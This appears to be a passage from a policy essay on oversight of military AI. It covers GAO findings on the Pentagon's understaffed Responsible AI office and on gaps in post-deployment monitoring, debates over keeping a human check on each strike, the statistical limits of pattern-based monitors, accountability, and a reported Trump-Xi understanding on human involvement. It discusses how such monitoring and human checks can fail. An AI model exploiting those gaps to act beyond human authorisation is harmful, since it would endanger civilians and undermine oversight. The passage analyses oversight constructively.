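Such a process needs testers, graders and people to monitor systems after release, and the Pentagon is short of them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the Pentagon's approach in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February. Its "Responsible AI" policy is meant to make these systems safe and trustworthy so that troops will adopt them faster. GAO found that the office in charge "faces collaboration and workforce challenges".

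The division that oversees the policy had filled three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation. A council where parts of the department could discuss problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and deal with the staffing gap, and the department agreed to both, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

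GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Without monitoring, nobody would notice drift or know when to withdraw permission. But the survey covered ten selected projects out of 378, some at an early stage, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. The tenets come from a memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said they don't have the force of a department instruction.

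Independent testing has shrunk too. The office that assesses how weapons perform in realistic conditions was cut from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth had described the functions he was cutting as redundant. Even if some were redundant, a department that wants to remove human checks based on evidence will need more testing than before.

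### Should judgement move to the design stage?

Santoro argues in a Modern War Institute essay that commanders rely on the final check too much. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and a drone operator sees one. She has to go by weak cues such as its movements, the time of day and how close it is to known threats. Santoro argues that she is guessing unless those cues are regular enough to guide her, and that if they are, engineers could in principle build them into a model, which wouldn't get tired or frightened.

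Any rule for the van also involves a trade-off between missed attacks and civilian deaths. Santoro thinks leaders should settle that trade-off beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement, because operators under pressure will each settle it differently. He would have people set limits at the design stage and then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, rather than second-guess each decision.

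Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, also predict that some overloaded operators will bundle many recommendations into one approval, some will accept whatever the AI recommends, and others will change its settings without permission, for example by lowering the priority of decisions or letting the software handle more of them. In each case the person moves from in the loop to on the loop or further, without authorisation. Their evidence is thin and consists mainly of two Israeli officers' descriptions of Lavender, an AI system that reportedly helped choose bombing targets in Gaza. One said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing but "a stamp of approval". The prediction also fits the artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept", and a review board could test it by logging group approvals and changes to settings.

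The strength of Santoro's argument depends on what the operator knows. He limits his claim to a person under extreme time pressure who has no more information than the system. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was close to that situation. But the officers who approved the Minab strike had days or more, and other people in the same government had noticed that the building was a school. A check that involved those people would have been far more useful than a final look at the same screen. Santoro would presumably prefer that engineers connect the missing records to the software instead, but they can do that only after somebody realises the records are missing.

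The usual reason for keeping a human check is that situations may arise that nobody foresaw. Santoro replies that if a case is too strange for a model trained on a great deal of data, a hurried operator is unlikely to do better. That is often true of choosing the right action, but an operator may only need to notice that something is odd and wait, as Petrov did when a Soviet satellite system reported too few missiles for a real attack. Designers can program a system to hold fire in unfamiliar conditions, but this works only if the system can detect that they are unfamiliar. Santoro also treats variation between operators as a weakness, but it gives some protection because operators are less likely than identical copies of software to all make the same mistake.

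Watching for patterns also has a drawback, which is that a pattern takes many errors to appear. Suppose a system's rate of wrongful strikes doubles from 1% to 2%. By the usual statistical standards, a monitor would need about 1,000 strikes to detect the change reliably, and about 20 of those would have hit the wrong target. That many errors would be tolerable if the system were disconnecting laptops, but with strikes it is a reason to keep a human check on each one wherever there is time to do it properly.

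The other reply concerns accountability. If an officer approves a strike on a school, investigators can ask what she knew and whether she was careless. Santoro answers that responsibility can extend, in different degrees, to everyone who designed, bought, tested and deployed the system, much as military law already separates honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing. But military law generally doesn't apply to a civilian engineer working for a supplier, and when 50 people each made a small, reasonable choice, investigators may find nobody at fault. NSPM-11 doesn't fill this gap, because it makes commanders accountable "at every level of command" for protecting Americans' civil liberties and privacy, not for mistaken strikes.

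A nominal check doesn't fill the responsibility gap either, because it only puts the operator in Elish's "moral crumple zone", where she is blamed for failures she had little power to prevent. It would be clearer for a named commander to authorise the system for a stated class of targets, place and period, after seeing its test results, and to answer for that choice. This fits Santoro's proposal and gives the critics a person to hold responsible. Where an operator has time and independent information, the commander could require her approval as well.

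### The understanding between Trump and Xi

Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television the next day that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Frudd reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

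This is the American account, and neither report quotes a Chinese statement. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding appears to go further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent gave two different standards. In the same interview he also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If humans must take part in any military decision that AI makes, an Army agent that disconnects a laptop by itself would break the agreement. If the rule covers only major operations, the agent may act alone, and perhaps a drone may attack a single truck alone too. "Involved" is also vague. It could describe an officer who studies each target for ten minutes,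 one who approves a hundred at once, or one who switched the system on last week.
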